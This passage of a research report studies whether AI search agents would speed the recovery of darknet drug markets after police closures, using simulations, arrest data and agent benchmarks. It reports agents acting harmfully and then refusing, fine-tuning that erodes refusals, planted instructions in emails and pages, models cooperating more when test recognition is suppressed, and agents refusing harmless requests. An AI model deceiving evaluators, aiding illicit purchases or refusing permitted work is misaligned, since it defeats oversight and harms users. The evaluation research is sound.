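Suppose a vendor needs one day to learn of the closure, two to find alternatives, three to judge them and 90 to rebuild ratings. Evolution's best sellers took about 90 days to rebuild theirs on Agora. The other figures are guesses, but they add up to the roughly six days that users took to gather on a new market. For simplicity, the example assumes that proving identity and restoring payment and delivery take no extra time.

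The whole recovery takes 96 days. An agent that makes the first three stages ten times faster cuts them from 6 days to 0.6, which shortens the recovery by about 6%, to 90.6 days.

If reputation is portable and the vendor needs only 6 days to win buyers' acceptance instead of 90, the agent cuts the total recovery time by 45%, from 12 days to 6.6. It saves 5.4 days in both cases, but that is a much larger share of the shorter recovery.

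The general formula uses S for the days that the agent can shorten, R for the remaining days and k for how many times faster the agent is:

- share of time saved = S × (1 − 1/k) ÷ (S + R)

Even an agent that finished the first three stages instantly would save only 6.25% in the first case and 50% in the second. Making agents faster than this would therefore add little. Changing the other assumptions matters more:

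| Assumption | Without an agent | With an agent | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings take 90 days | 96 days | 90.6 days | 6% |
| Same, but the agent can't speed up judging | 96 days | 93.3 days | 3% |
| Same as the first row, but judging takes 30 days | 123 days | 93.3 days | 24% |
| Reputation is portable | 12 days | 6.6 days | 45% |
| Same, but the agent can't speed up judging | 12 days | 9.3 days | 23% |

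The 24% saving is the least realistic. Someone who takes 30 days to judge a market is probably waiting to see whether it survives, as a cautious user might have done after Hansa, and an agent can't shorten that wait.

Days are also an incomplete measure, because a vendor earns nothing while looking for a market but earns something while rebuilding ratings. Suppose a vendor who normally sells $1,000 a day sells nothing for 6 days, then sells 5% less than usual for 90 days. The vendor loses $6,000 and then $4,500. The agent cuts the first loss to $600, which reduces the total from $10,500 to $5,100, or by about half. If sales instead fall by half during the 90 days, the agent still saves $5,400, but that is only 11% of a $51,000 loss. The data on Evolution's sellers can't show which case is closer to the truth, because it is unclear how many orders they lost.

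### Faster returns and extra returns

An agent could also affect how many vendors return, and this effect could be large even if the agent saves little time for vendors who would have returned anyway.

Suppose reopening takes a vendor 20 hours, mostly searching and comparing, and the vendor values that time at $25 an hour, or $500 in total. An agent that cut the work to 5 hours, or $125, would bring back a vendor who expects to earn $300 but make no difference to one who expects to earn $20,000 and would return anyway. Many vendors could be small enough for the time saved to matter, since about 70% of sellers in Soska and Christin's data never sold more than $1,000 worth of goods. But fear of arrest also deters vendors, and an agent doesn't reduce it. If the smaller vendor would also need $1,000 to accept that risk, they would stay away even with the agent.

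These extra vendors would account for little of the trade. Fonseca dos Reis, Teytelboym and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying key players in dark web marketplaces*, used 40 million Bitcoin transactions from 2011 to 2021 to study 31 markets. They sorted traders into buyers and sellers by their payment patterns, such as how much more money they received than they sent. Only 5% of the sellers received 81% of the money paid to sellers. The figures include direct deals outside the markets, so the split on any one market may differ.

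Suppose the largest 5% of vendors made 81% of sales in a closed market with 1,000 vendors and sales of $1 million a week. The 50 largest vendors would then have sold $810,000 a week, and the other 950 would have sold $190,000.

If an agent doubles the smaller vendors' return rate from 8% to 16%, 76 more of them come back. Together they sell about $15,200 a week, or 1.5% of the market's former sales. If half of the 50 large vendors would return anyway and an agent brings them back 5.4 days sooner, they make a one-time gain of about $312,000 in sales. The extra small vendors would need about 21 weeks to sell as much.

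Total trade would mainly reflect the large vendors' earlier return, while the number of active vendors would mainly reflect the 76 small ones. Public health researchers might give the small vendors more weight than their share of sales, because each can sell a dangerous batch.

### The case for a large effect

Search agents would speed recovery most if vendors can now carry their reputations from one market to another. Many markets have adopted systems for verifying vendors since 2017, and established vendors know how to use their keys. Most of the remaining delay might then come from finding and judging a market.

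Europol also reports that markets have become smaller and shorter-lived. With no obvious successor, users have to compare more options, and do so more often. If a vendor with a portable reputation loses three markets in a year, recovery would take a total of 36 days without an agent, at 12 days per market, and about 20 days with one.

A few days could also matter to police planning several operations in a row. *Topology, robustness, and structural controllability of the Brazilian Federal Police*, a study of a police database of criminal relationships, notes that a network takes time to adapt after an attack. If police strike again within that time, they face a network that hasn't reorganised. The study used only one snapshot of the relationships, so it couldn't measure how long adapting takes.

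In the example with portable reputation, police who could strike again after ten days would catch vendors still recovering if recovery took 12 days, but not if it took 6.6. Cutting recovery from 96 days to 90.6 would make no difference to those police.

### The case for a small effect

Search agents might have only a small effect, because users could already find new markets without them. Most of those who migrated found the same new market within days. About 90% of Evolution's sellers didn't move to Agora even though its location was well known, so neither group lacked a list of markets.

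Sellers active on several markets at once were probably the best informed, and they had the highest typical incomes in Fonseca dos Reis and colleagues' data. Their number fell by 97% after the AlphaBay and Hansa closures and was still low when the data ended in February 2021. The number of buyers recovered quickly, and more buyers than before used several markets at once.

This can still be consistent with the finding that 89% of vendors with shops on both closed and surviving markets kept selling after Operation Onymous, because a vendor who loses one of two shops is still selling but no longer counts as a multi-market seller. Many of these sellers may have stayed in business on a single market. Others may have kept their money from different markets separate, in which case one person would appear in the Bitcoin data as several sellers.

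The article is also inconsistent about sellers as a whole. Fonseca dos Reis and colleagues write in one place that the number of sellers didn't return to its earlier level, and in another that every group except the multi-market sellers recovered. The collapse in multi-market selling is clearer than any fall in the total number of sellers.

The case that search agents would have a small effect is stronger for vendors who have to earn new ratings, because researchers have measured how long that takes: three months. The case for a large effect is more convincing for buyers and for vendors whose regular customers will follow them, but it depends on changes since 2017 whose effect nobody has measured in days.

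### A simulated cannabis network

Researchers can also use simulations to study whether easier searching would help a network recover, and to compare many police strategies on the same network, which real operations can't do. Duxbury and Haynie (2019), in *Criminal network security*, argue that a network's resilience depends on how much damage it can withstand and how long it takes to recover. A static map of who knows whom covers only how much damage the network can withstand.

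Duijn, Kashirin and Sloot (2014) simulated a network of cannabis growers in the Netherlands. According to Public Safety Canada's *Criminal Network Disruption* (2016), they built it from police intelligence and arrest records covering January 2008 to January 2012. They gave each person a role in the business, such as coordinator, owner of a shop selling growing equipment, or specialist.

The simulation then removed people using five strategies. Two removed those with the best connections, two removed those with the most valuable skills, and one removed people at random. After each removal, the missing person's contacts looked for a replacement through their own social network. Duijn and colleagues tried three rules for choosing the replacement, which selected the best-connected candidate, the socially closest candidate, or a random one.

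None of the five strategies disrupted the network effectively. Some made it more efficient, with shorter chains of contacts linking its members. Duijn and colleagues suggest that the original network was poorly organised and that losing people forced it to improve. They also found that police do better against recently formed networks.

People in this simulation could replace those they lost by searching only among their own contacts. Making it easier to search beyond those contacts would therefore add little for common roles. It might help more in replacing people with rare skills, since specialists were among the network's weak points.

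But a wider search also turns up strangers. *Disrupting resilient criminal networks through data analysis*, a study of the Sicilian Mafia, notes that replacements often come from nearby in the social network, because criminal ties tend to grow out of existing ones such as kinship. A name supplied by an agent is of little use if nobody can vouch for the person.

Duijn and colleagues expect a network that keeps becoming more efficient as it reorganises to become more visible to police over time. In a simulation paper on drug trafficking organisations, Manzi and Calderoni similarly describe how sharing information makes a group more efficient but exposes more of it.

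Later work with the Dutch National Police found a similar pattern. The University of Amsterdam's *Could police crackdowns actually help criminal networks* (2025) reports that arresting key people can break up a network, but that its members then regroup into smaller, more organised groups.

### A simulated darknet market

A second simulation is closer to the question because it covers a darknet market, where vendors and buyers are usually strangers who rely on ratings instead of family ties. Duxbury and Haynie (2020), in *The responsiveness of criminal networks to intentional attacks*, collected records of 16,847 drug purchases that 7,126 buyers made from 169 vendors in the market's first 14 months. They estimated what made buyers choose a vendor and found that reputation had a strong influence.

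They then changed the data to imitate different police strategies and let simulated buyers choose vendors by the same rules. They tested each strategy at four levels of intensity and ran every version 100 times. At the lowest level, the results were:

| Simulated action | Effect on the number of purchases |
|---|---|
| Remove the 20% of vendors with the most buyers | No significant change |
| Remove the 20% of buyers with the fewest links to vendors | 13.2% fewer |
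| Reduce vendors' ratings by 20% | 13.1% fewer |

The market looks much more vulnerable when only past purchases are considered. Removing ten vendors would leave 20.3% of buyers without anyone they had bought from. In the simulation, buyers could turn to the remaining vendors, so removing even the top fifth made no significant difference. At higher levels of removal, removing vendors reduced trade more than the other two strategies did. The drop from removing buyers is partly due to the fact that removed buyers can't buy anything.

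The simulated buyers could already compare every vendor on the market without effort, which helps explain why losing the biggest vendors had so little effect. An agent that only found more vendors would not have helped them. Reducing vendors' ratings, which is closer to what happens when a vendor has to start again on a new market, left an average of 372 more buyers who bought nothing. Buyers with few links to vendors were the most likely to drop out.

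If an agent could restore the missing ratings and buyers believed them, it might bring some of these occasional customers back. More buyers would then return, but established customers would not necessarily return faster.

The simulation can't be used to estimate a recovery time from this, because its steps don't correspond to days and its market never closes, so nobody has to look for another one. Duxbury and Haynie conclude that buyers become more cautious after an attack, but their simulated buyers follow the same rules throughout, so the result shows how buyers following those rules behave when ratings fall. Real buyers might also change their rules, for example by refusing to use any new market after an operation like Hansa.

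### Impostors who use AI too

Every closure attracts people who pretend to be the lost market or its vendors. With AI, this takes less work. TRM Labs reports that one scammer can now run hundreds of conversations with victims at once, in several languages, which once took a whole team. That finding is about cryptocurrency scams in general, but a false vendor needs the same abilities to persuade worried customers.

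A large increase in fake sites could outweigh the benefit of better checking. Suppose a hypothetical agent accepts 95% of genuine sites and rejects 90% of fakes. With 10 genuine sites and 10 fakes, it accepts 9.5 genuine sites and 1 fake on average, so about 10% of the sites it recommends are fake. If impostors use AI to produce 100 fakes, the agent accepts 10 of them at the same accuracy, and just over half of the sites it recommends are fake.

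Genuine sites would still have some advantages because people discuss them more, and an agent could give little weight to a site that nobody had mentioned before the closure. But impostors can also fake discussion, and an agent may treat ten invented recommendations as ten independent opinions.

PGP signatures protect better against impostors, because convincing writing doesn't help forge them. Impostors would therefore have most success with buyers who don't check signatures and with customers of vendors who never had a key.

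### Sending everyone to the same market

On average, about two thirds of migrating users went to the same market in the first week after a closure. Agents could raise that share because many would run on the same few language models and read the same forum posts, so they would often recommend the same market.

Suppose 10,000 users are looking for a new market, and agents raise the share who choose the most popular one from 66% to 90%. If its administrators then disappear with the money, they steal from 9,000 of these users instead of 6,600. Having more users in one market would also make another exit scam or police operation more likely.

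Duxbury and Haynie describe a similar problem with vendors. Buyers try to stay safe by choosing the vendors with the best reputations, but this concentrates trade on a few people and makes the network easier to damage. No single buyer can fix this by choosing a worse vendor.

An agent that compared many small markets might instead spread users out, especially if it warned them about keeping money on a popular site. There is no evidence yet about which would happen, but crowding seems more likely at first because popularity is one of the few facts about a market that an agent can easily find.

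### What a browsing agent gives away

Using an agent can leave new traces. For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a test website that recorded how visitors typed, scrolled and moved the mouse. They had seven AI agents that can operate a web browser try to book a flight, shop and post on a forum there, with 1,000 runs per agent across the three tasks. They also asked 56 students to do the same tasks.

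Several of the agents used the same kind of browser, so they were hard to tell apart by technical details of the browser. Their behaviour was much more distinctive. Some pasted whole passages instead of typing them, and some jumped straight to a button without moving the mouse. A classifier trained on such data detected all seven agents, while the bot detection sold by Cloudflare, which helps websites block unwanted traffic, caught only one.

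This test favoured the classifier because it had already seen examples of all seven agents. Wang and colleagues warn that future agents may behave more like people. The method also needs a script that runs in the visitor's browser, so it would collect nothing on a site that works without scripts.

Police who secretly ran a market could learn which agent a visitor was using without learning who the visitor was, since thousands of other people might use the same agent. The clue would be most useful combined with others, such as the time of each visit.

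A commercial agent can leave a more direct record, because its developer may store a user's requests alongside an account name and payment details. Running an open-weight model avoids this but is less convenient, and the agent may be weaker. Market administrators might also block agents to protect their sites from automated traffic.

### Police tools for linking accounts

Police also need to search after a closure, and they have records that the public doesn't. A seized server can contain messages, orders and payment addresses. An investigator can compare these with the public pages of markets that are still open to find vendors who have returned.

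According to TRM Labs, AI can group cryptocurrency addresses and trace money between blockchains in minutes, work that once took specialists days. TRM sells such software, so its estimate of the time saved may be too high. TRM also says that a person still makes the final decision.

Language models could extend this from payments to text. A vendor who changes both name and key may still describe products the same way, make the same spelling mistakes or answer complaints with the same phrases. Van Wegberg and Verburgh found a few such vendors on Dream Market by hand, through slips such as an old email address. A model could look for such slips across many more accounts. Vendors could use AI to rewrite their text, but that would not change payment records or old messages that police already hold.

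Even a system that rarely matches the wrong accounts could produce many false matches, because it has so many pairs to compare. Suppose police compare 3,200 vendors from a closed market with 3,200 accounts on other markets, which makes 10.24 million pairs. If 250 of the vendors have returned and the system finds 80% of them, it makes 200 correct matches. If it also wrongly matches one pair in 100,000, it makes about 102 false matches. About a third of the accounts it flags would then belong to someone else, so investigators would need other evidence before making an arrest.

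A search agent could help vendors most by linking their accounts on a new market to the reputations they earned on an old one, but police could also use that link to see whose accounts they are.

### Arrests after the markets were gone

Police still pursue people long after a market has closed. On 12 November 2026, Europol and the US authorities announced 354 arrests from Operation TorNado, which targeted users of Archetyp and four other closed markets, as well as people who used forums, messaging services and single-vendor shops.

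*Map shows global dark web crackdown as FBI announces arrests* (King, 2026) reports 132 arrests in the United States, 59 in the United Kingdom, 45 in Hungary and 41 in Germany. Police seized more than 5.7 metric tons of drugs, 209 firearms and over $234 million in cash and cryptocurrency. The arrest total leaves out other contact with police, such as the 159 interrogations in Finland, where police made one arrest, according to Zorz.

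Lahousse explains that police usually take a market offline first and then work out who traded there. For TorNado, Europol's analysts traced payments on the blockchain and compared cases from different countries to identify the main targets. This is evidence that old records can lead to arrests, but not that AI produced those arrests. The US Department of Justice stresses that the suspects are innocent until proven guilty.

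The announcement doesn't report how many of the 354 had moved to another market. Some may have stopped trading when their market closed, and police may have found others through their activity on messaging services. TorNado therefore shows that arrests can follow migration, but not whether people who moved quickly were more likely to be caught.

Records from a closed market can remain useful to police for years. The Department of Justice's *Law Enforcement Seize Record Amounts of Illegal Drugs* announced 270 arrests from an earlier operation, RapTor. Security Affairs' *Operation RapTor led to the arrest of 270 dark web vendors* reports that the intelligence came from the takedowns of four markets: Nemesis, Bohemia, Kingdom and Tor2Door. TorNado went after users of the same four markets, plus Archetyp. It ran until October 2026, more than two years after Dutch police identified Bohemia's administrators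 in June 2024.

Large vendors have the most to fear from the investigations that follow a takedown. Europol, quoted by Security Affairs, describes a takedown as the start of investigations into "high-value vendors", and the head of the FBI's darknet drug team said of TorNado that "we're going after the big fish". The early return of these vendors would also restore the most trade. An agent might help one of them reopen five days sooner, but police could still be using the old market's records two years later.

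## What do existing tests of web agents show, and what do they miss?

By late 2026 the best AI agents answered about nine in ten hard search questions correctly. The best agents tested earlier that year finished fewer than half of their long tasks across live websites. Models that run on a developer's servers tend to refuse openly harmful requests more often than open-weight models do. These results give a rough idea of what an agent could do for someone looking for a new market, but they don't measure how much sooner that person would find one.

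### Long searches and long tasks

| Test | What the agent had to do | Model and score | Date | Partial credit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | Find short answers on the open web | GPT-6 Astra, 91.5% | September 2026 | No |
| OSWorld 2.0, offline part | Complete long tasks on a computer | GPT-6 Astra, 72.6% | September 2026 | Yes |
| Agents' Last Exam | Complete long professional tasks | Gemini 4 Carbon, 45.9% | Autumn 2026 | No |
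| Odysseys | Complete long tasks across several live websites | Claude Opus 4.6, 44.5% | April 2026 | No |
| ClawBench | Fill in and submit forms on live websites | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 33.3% | Spring 2026 | No |

The two GPT-6 Astra scores come from OpenAI's announcement of the model, *GPT-6 Astra*. Open-weight models are close behind on BrowseComp. Steel.dev's October 2026 leaderboard lists Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at 91.2%. AREX-2, a much smaller open-weight system with 27 billion parameters, scored 84.0%, about the same as Claude Opus 4.6.

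BrowseComp questions have fixed answers, so an agent can keep searching until the evidence fits. AREX-2, for example, could take up to 1,500 turns. After a takedown, the best answer to where everyone has gone may change within days, and several answers may look right at first.

*Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the work of comparing many sites. It has 200 tasks, many of them from the browsing histories of volunteers in the United States and Britain. Each task has about six requirements on average, such as finding a price or confirming a date. A language model checks the agent's screenshots against each requirement, and the task counts as finished only if the agent has met all of them.

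Claude Opus 4.6 finished 98% of the easy tasks, 72% of the medium ones and 11% of the hard ones. It often kept gathering information and ran out of steps before producing the document the user wanted. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both failed tasks that involved 10 to 30 places, such as planning a trip to every Major League Baseball stadium, because they never got past the first phase. Comparing dozens of vendors across several markets would have a similar structure.

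One task that GPT-5.4 did finish resembles a vendor search. The agent had to find ten knee surgeons in New York, check each one's official profile for a particular operation, and enter them in a spreadsheet. It met every requirement in 93 steps. But illicit vendors have no official profiles. The nearest equivalent is a PGP signature, and some vendors have no key or have deliberately abandoned theirs.

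*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can complete 153 everyday tasks on 144 live sites, such as making a purchase or applying for a job. The test software blocks the final submission, so no real order goes through. Some agents failed because a site detected automated traffic, and others refused harmless requests or stopped just before submitting.

Scores also depend heavily on the software around the model. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed similar shares of the Odysseys tasks, 33.5% and 31.0%. On ClawBench, GPT-5.4 completed 6.5%, about a fifth of Sonnet's score. Odysseys ran each model with its developer's recommended settings, whereas ClawBench ran all of them in the same browser-control software. The two tests also use different tasks, so the software may explain only part of the gap.

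Newer models probably do better on both tests, but the later results in the table don't show by how much. OSWorld 2.0 has 108 long workflows, according to Snorkel AI, and OpenAI used only the part that works without internet access. The 72.6% score also includes partial credit, which can hide many unfinished tasks. On the hard Odysseys tasks, Opus 4.6 met an average of 53% of the requirements but finished only 11% of the tasks. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* shows a similar gap for Gemini 4 Carbon, a model from October 2026, which averaged 77.4% but passed only 45.9% of the tasks.

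### How a harmful-task test works

Researchers place an agent in a controlled environment, such as a simulated website, and give it a request it should refuse. They record both whether it refuses and whether it completes the task, because an agent that doesn't refuse may still not be capable enough to do harm. They also give it similar harmless tasks to see whether an agent that refuses harmful requests can still do useful work or refuses everything.

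Two early tests are AgentHarm (2024) and SafeArena (2025). In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) criticise AgentHarm for using artificial tools with fixed outputs, and SafeArena for covering few environments. The original scores on both tests come from models that developers have since replaced several times, so they are poor evidence about agents in late 2026.

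Chen and colleagues also found that agents running on two common frameworks, from OpenAI and Google, often carried out a harmful action and then refused the request. A test that checked only for a written refusal, and not what the agent had done, would have counted these cases as safe.

### Refusing or merely failing

*Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (Hahm, Min and colleagues, 2025) examines whether training a model to use the web makes it less safe. The researchers trained three small open-weight models on ordinary, harmless web tasks. Before and after this training, they tested the models on WebDojo, the paper's own set of 70 harmful web tasks, including buying illegal goods, and 70 harmless ones.

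The reported percentages match a total of 63 harmful tasks, apparently because a few others were set aside to develop a defence. The counts below assume that no agent both completed and refused the same task.

| Model | Training | Completed | Refused | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Before | 15 | 20 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | After | 39 | 5 | 19 |
| GLM-4-9B | Before | 17 | 2 | 44 |
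| GLM-4-9B | After | 34 | 3 | 26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Before | 9 | 2 | 52 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | After | 36 | 8 | 19 |

All three models completed at least twice as many harmful tasks after the training. Hahm and colleagues describe this as a loss of safety, which fits Llama, because it refused far less often. The other two models had hardly refused anything before the training and refused slightly more after it. They completed more harmful tasks because the training made them more competent at tasks they had mostly been failing.

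At first, the Qwen model completed only 14% of the harmful tasks, but it refused just 3%. A weak agent's low completion rate is therefore little evidence that a more capable agent would also complete few harmful tasks.

The exact rates are less certain than the direction of the change. Hahm and colleagues report that a trained Llama agent completed 62% of the harmful tasks and refused 8% in the first experiment, but completed 76% and refused none in the second. The models tested are also much weaker than the agents of late 2026. The study is therefore better evidence that training can change an agent's safety than of how often a current agent would help someone buy illegal goods.

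### Thousands of simulated misuse cases

The DecodingTrust-Agent Platform is newer and much larger. Chen and colleagues built more than 50 simulated services, including copies of Gmail, PayPal and Slack, and wrote 6,682 tasks, 3,876 of which involve an attack. For each attack, a program checks the state of the simulated service, for example whether money has moved.

In one part of the test, the user is honest, but someone else has planted instructions in an email, a tool or a web page. In the other, the user asks the agent to do something harmful. The second part is more relevant to a vendor or buyer who wants help after a takedown. Its highest attack success rate was 59.6%, for an agent that combined the OpenClaw framework with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model. Chen and colleagues conclude that agents built on open-weight models are more susceptible to direct misuse.

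The 59.6% rate comes from attacks that an automated attacker had refined to be effective and human reviewers had then checked. Most users would be less skilled, so the agent wouldn't necessarily comply with 60% of ordinary harmful requests. The rate also depends on both the model and the framework, and another framework might have stopped more of the attacks.

Low success rates can be misleading too. Agents built on Google's Gemini models were less vulnerable when the user was the attacker, but Chen and colleagues suggest this may partly reflect their being worse at following instructions. Agents in general resisted requests for obviously harmful content better than they spotted harm that emerged over several steps. A search for a new market might look harmless at each step, especially if the agent only summarises public discussions.

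### What developers reported in 2026

AI companies publish a system card with each major model, describing its abilities and the results of safety tests. In 2026, Anthropic tested whether its models would help with malicious tasks when they could operate a computer. The results were mostly steady or better:

- Claude Sonnet 5, in June, improved on Sonnet 4.6 in agent safety overall, according to Anthropic. On hacking-related coding tests it refused malicious requests much more reliably, but it also refused more harmless ones.
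- Claude Mythos 5, also in June, scored between two earlier models on computer-use safety, as Anthropic reported.
- Claude Opus 5, in July, matched or improved on Opus 4.8, by the account of Anthropic.
- Claude Mythos 5.1, in September, refused malicious computer-use requests about as often as recent Claude models, though it handled single harmful questions in chat somewhat worse.

A comparison with the previous model shows whether safety is improving but not how often either model would help someone find a darknet market. The tests also cover many kinds of misuse, and a model that refuses nearly all requests to build malware could still answer most questions about where a market's users have moved.

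OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra caused bad outcomes in 2.4% of cases on the company's own computer-use safety test, compared with 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The test measured whether the agent would do damage that its user hadn't intended, so an agent could do very well on it and still carry out a harmful request exactly as the user wanted.

Models may also behave better when they detect that they are being tested. Anthropic examined this by suppressing the internal signals in Claude Opus 4.6 that are associated with recognising a test. The model then cooperated with misuse modestly more often, according to the system card quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Laboratory tests may therefore somewhat overstate how often models refuse in real use, though the extra cooperation could also be a side effect of altering the signals.

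### Why refusals limit hosted models more

A hosted model runs on its developer's servers, so the developer can add outside checks to the model's own refusals. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI uses programs that monitor the agent's reasoning and actions and automatically stop activity that may be unauthorised. It has also added protections against hacking. These systems show how much a developer can see and interrupt, although they weren't built to detect drug buyers. A user who gets past one refusal may still face another check or lose the account.

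People who run an open-weight model themselves decide whether to add a filter, and they can train the model further. The developer can't watch their requests, close their account or recall copies they have downloaded. Hahm and colleagues found with Llama that even training on harmless tasks can unintentionally remove most of a model's refusals.

As a remedy, Hahm and colleagues also tested making the trained Llama agent begin every response with "I can't". The agent then refused every harmful WebDojo task, but its success rate on a separate set of harmless tasks fell from 22% to 10%. A more carefully chosen opening preserved almost all of its success on harmless tasks. Neither opening protects against users who can switch it off.

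Further training can weaken refusals even in hosted models. Hahm and colleagues also trained two hosted models on harmless programming tasks. Afterward, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash refused 3% of harmful programming requests, down from 20%, while GPT-4o mini's refusal rate fell only from 40% to 37%. The models' developers could still monitor or withdraw them.

Until recently, open-weight models were much less capable than hosted ones. On Odysseys, the best open-weight model finished 13.5% of tasks, less than a third of Opus 4.6's score. By October, the gap on BrowseComp between GPT-6 Astra and the open-weight Kimi K3 was 0.3 percentage points. If similar progress extends to longer tasks, refusals by hosted models will do less to limit determined users.

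Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and needs far more computing power than most people own, but smaller agents are easier to run. *Fara-7B* (Awadallah, Lara and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft web agent with 7 billion parameters that fits on a personal device and costs a few cents per task. Microsoft trained it to stop and ask before it buys anything or sends personal information. This protects users from the agent's mistakes, but a user who wants to make an illegal purchase can approve it.

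### Can an agent recognise a trap?

After Archetyp closed, fake copies of the market appeared within 48 hours. An agent that finds pages quickly but can't tell which are genuine could lead its user to one of them. The closest test of this ability to tell them apart uses ordinary online shopping.

Shi, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces*, gave five agents 45 shopping tasks on a simulated store. They added seven kinds of deception, including misleading pop-ups, links that led to a different site, extra items in the cart and totals that didn't match the listed prices. They ran every task with a brief warning that websites might not be trustworthy, and again with detailed safety rules.

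| Deception | Unsafe actions with a brief warning | With detailed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pop-up | 0–100% | 0–41% |
| Link to a different site | 100% | 84–100% |
| Extra item in the cart | 100% | 11–27% |
| Total inflated by 20% | 100% | 75–100% |

The ranges cover the five agents, and the rates count only runs in which an agent got far enough to encounter the deception. The weakest agents may have had fewer than a dozen such runs at the checkout, so small differences between agents mean little.

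GPT-5.1 ignored every ordinary pop-up but followed every altered link and missed every inflated total, so its skill at avoiding obvious tricks evidently didn't carry over to subtle ones. It caught the wrong total more often when Shi and colleagues made the discrepancy larger by raising the price by 50% or 100%.

The detailed rules helped most with extra items in the cart, where GPT-5.1's unsafe actions fell from 100% to 11%. But the share of tasks it completed also fell, from 53% to 9%, so in most cases it avoided the trap without finishing the user's shopping. Similarly, an agent that rejected nearly every market would protect a buyer from fakes but wouldn't help them find a new market.

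The altered links most closely resemble a false market address. They looked normal on screen, and the only sign of the change was in the page's underlying text, which the agents also received. An agent that doesn't check where a link leads could make the same mistake on a hacked market directory.

None of the seven deceptions that Shi and colleagues tested involved a dishonest seller with a convincing history. They tested whether agents noticed something wrong on a page, but an impostor's page can be entirely consistent. Hansa had nothing visibly wrong with it while police covertly controlled it. The agents in the study were from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may notice altered links and prices more often.

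### What compliance and completion scores leave out

A high completion score doesn't show that an agent saves time. On Odysseys, Claude Opus 4.6 finished 44.5% of tasks. It took about 30 minutes per 100 steps and averaged 81 steps per task, or roughly 24 minutes. If a user waits for the agent and has to start from scratch whenever it fails, the agent saves time on average only on tasks that would take the user more than about 55 minutes alone. For the hard tasks, with 11% success and 30 minutes per run, the break-even point is about four and a half hours.

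This calculation is pessimistic, since half-finished work can be useful and people can do other things while an agent runs. Newer agents are also faster. OpenAI estimates that GPT-6 Astra needs about 40 minutes for an OSWorld 2.0 task, compared with 75 for its predecessor. But a vendor deciding whether to use an agent would compare it with an evening spent reading forums, not with an older model, and the test scores don't include that comparison.

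Test designers also tend to screen out websites that don't work. Jang and colleagues checked that the websites in their tasks were accessible and revised or dropped tasks that failed the check, while Zhang and colleagues excluded unavailable sites. These choices are sensible for a fair test of everyday browsing, but they mean that agents rarely have to cope with the sudden loss of their main source, as happens after a takedown.

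When some sites blocked Opus 4.6 during Odysseys, it looked for archived copies and recovered information such as a class schedule. This is a small hint of how agents might cope after a market closes. An archived page could show who used to sell there but not where they have gone, so an agent that treated it as current would give a confident but useless answer.

The other important thing these tests miss is wrong matches. Suppose ten vendors have moved and two agents each find eight of them. The first agent leaves the other two blank, while the second names impostors in their place. Both agents score 80% if the test counts only correct matches, even though a buyer who relied on the second could lose money to an impostor.

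Web agents can complete the final step of a task and still get the details wrong. In May 2026, the leaderboard for TIGER-Lab's *ClawBench* had one entry for its newer task set. That agent sent the expected kind of final request in 63 of 130 tasks, but the request contained the right details in only 24. Counting all 63 as successes would have more than doubled the agent's score.

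## What evaluation would measure the effect on recovery time?

A randomised experiment in an invented marketplace for harmless goods would measure the effect most directly. Researchers would close the marketplace, ask volunteers to find a seller they used to buy from, and compare how long this takes with and without an AI search agent. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment, but researchers have tried most of its parts separately, in invented markets built to study police tactics and in trials of what people can do with AI help.

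The experiment would measure only the search. To estimate recovery time, researchers would have to combine its result with records of real closures. Those records would add most of the uncertainty.

### Earlier experiments with invented markets

*Policing Illegal Drug and Wildlife Trades* (Sebagh, 2021) describes a pilot at the University of Oxford in which 138 volunteers traded in a fictitious market under attacks on trust. *Cooperation and distrust in extra-legal networks* (Sebagh, Lusthaus and colleagues, 2022) presents the pilot as a feasibility study.

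The volunteers played buyers and vendors for 30 rounds. In each round, two vendors each set a price and secretly chose a quality for an unnamed product. A buyer picked one of them, the vendor decided whether to send the product, and the buyer left a rating. In some sessions, the computer replaced 15% of ratings with random ones. In others, it cancelled 15% of deliveries to simulate police posing as vendors and failing to deliver.

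The median asking price was 22.5 tokens in the undisturbed market, 15 with false ratings and 20 with cancelled deliveries. Vendors also offered more low-quality products under both attacks. But buyers almost always bought something, and vendors chose to send about nine in ten orders in every version.

Sebagh's price comparison is less precise than it looks because it treats 2,760 prices as independent observations. The prices came from 92 vendors who set 30 each, and a vendor who sets a low price in one round will probably do so again in the next.

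*How to Disrupt a Market* (Gallo, Heath and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment by a team that included three people who had worked on the pilot. The 392 participants traded in markets of three sellers and four buyers for 20 rounds, with attacks on 20% of ratings, deliveries or both. Failed deliveries cut market efficiency, the share of possible gains from trade that players achieved, from 29% to 9% in the last ten rounds. False ratings had no significant effect on efficiency.

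Gallo and colleagues suggest that buyers relied on their own experience of a seller instead of the ratings. In the pilot, the computer regrouped players after every round, so buyers had little chance to build relationships with particular sellers. An experiment on recovery should therefore give buyers time to get to know a seller before the market closes. Otherwise they have little reason to look for that seller again.

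Gallo and colleagues also counted each market as one observation, because players in the same market affect one another. The 392 players therefore provided only 14 observations for each version.

Neither experiment closed the market. Sebagh suggests that later experiments could offer participants several fictitious marketplaces to move to, which is close to what a recovery test needs. Volunteers can also play more organised roles, as in *Examining illicit networks in laboratory experiments with a preliminary focus on communication* (2023), where strangers acted as managers and coordinators of a mock illicit network.

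### A marketplace that closes

In the proposed experiment, researchers would build a small private web with no internet connection. Volunteers would spend an hour buying a harmless product, such as handmade pottery, mostly from one seller. They would pay with tokens they could later exchange for real money. The marketplace would then go offline without explanation, and each volunteer would have three hours to find their old seller and pay for one more order.

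The private web would contain:

- the seller's new shop, sometimes under the old name and sometimes under a new one
- impostors who have copied the seller's name, pictures and descriptions
- dead ends, such as abandoned markets and out-of-date directory pages
- a forum with true, mistaken and dishonest posts

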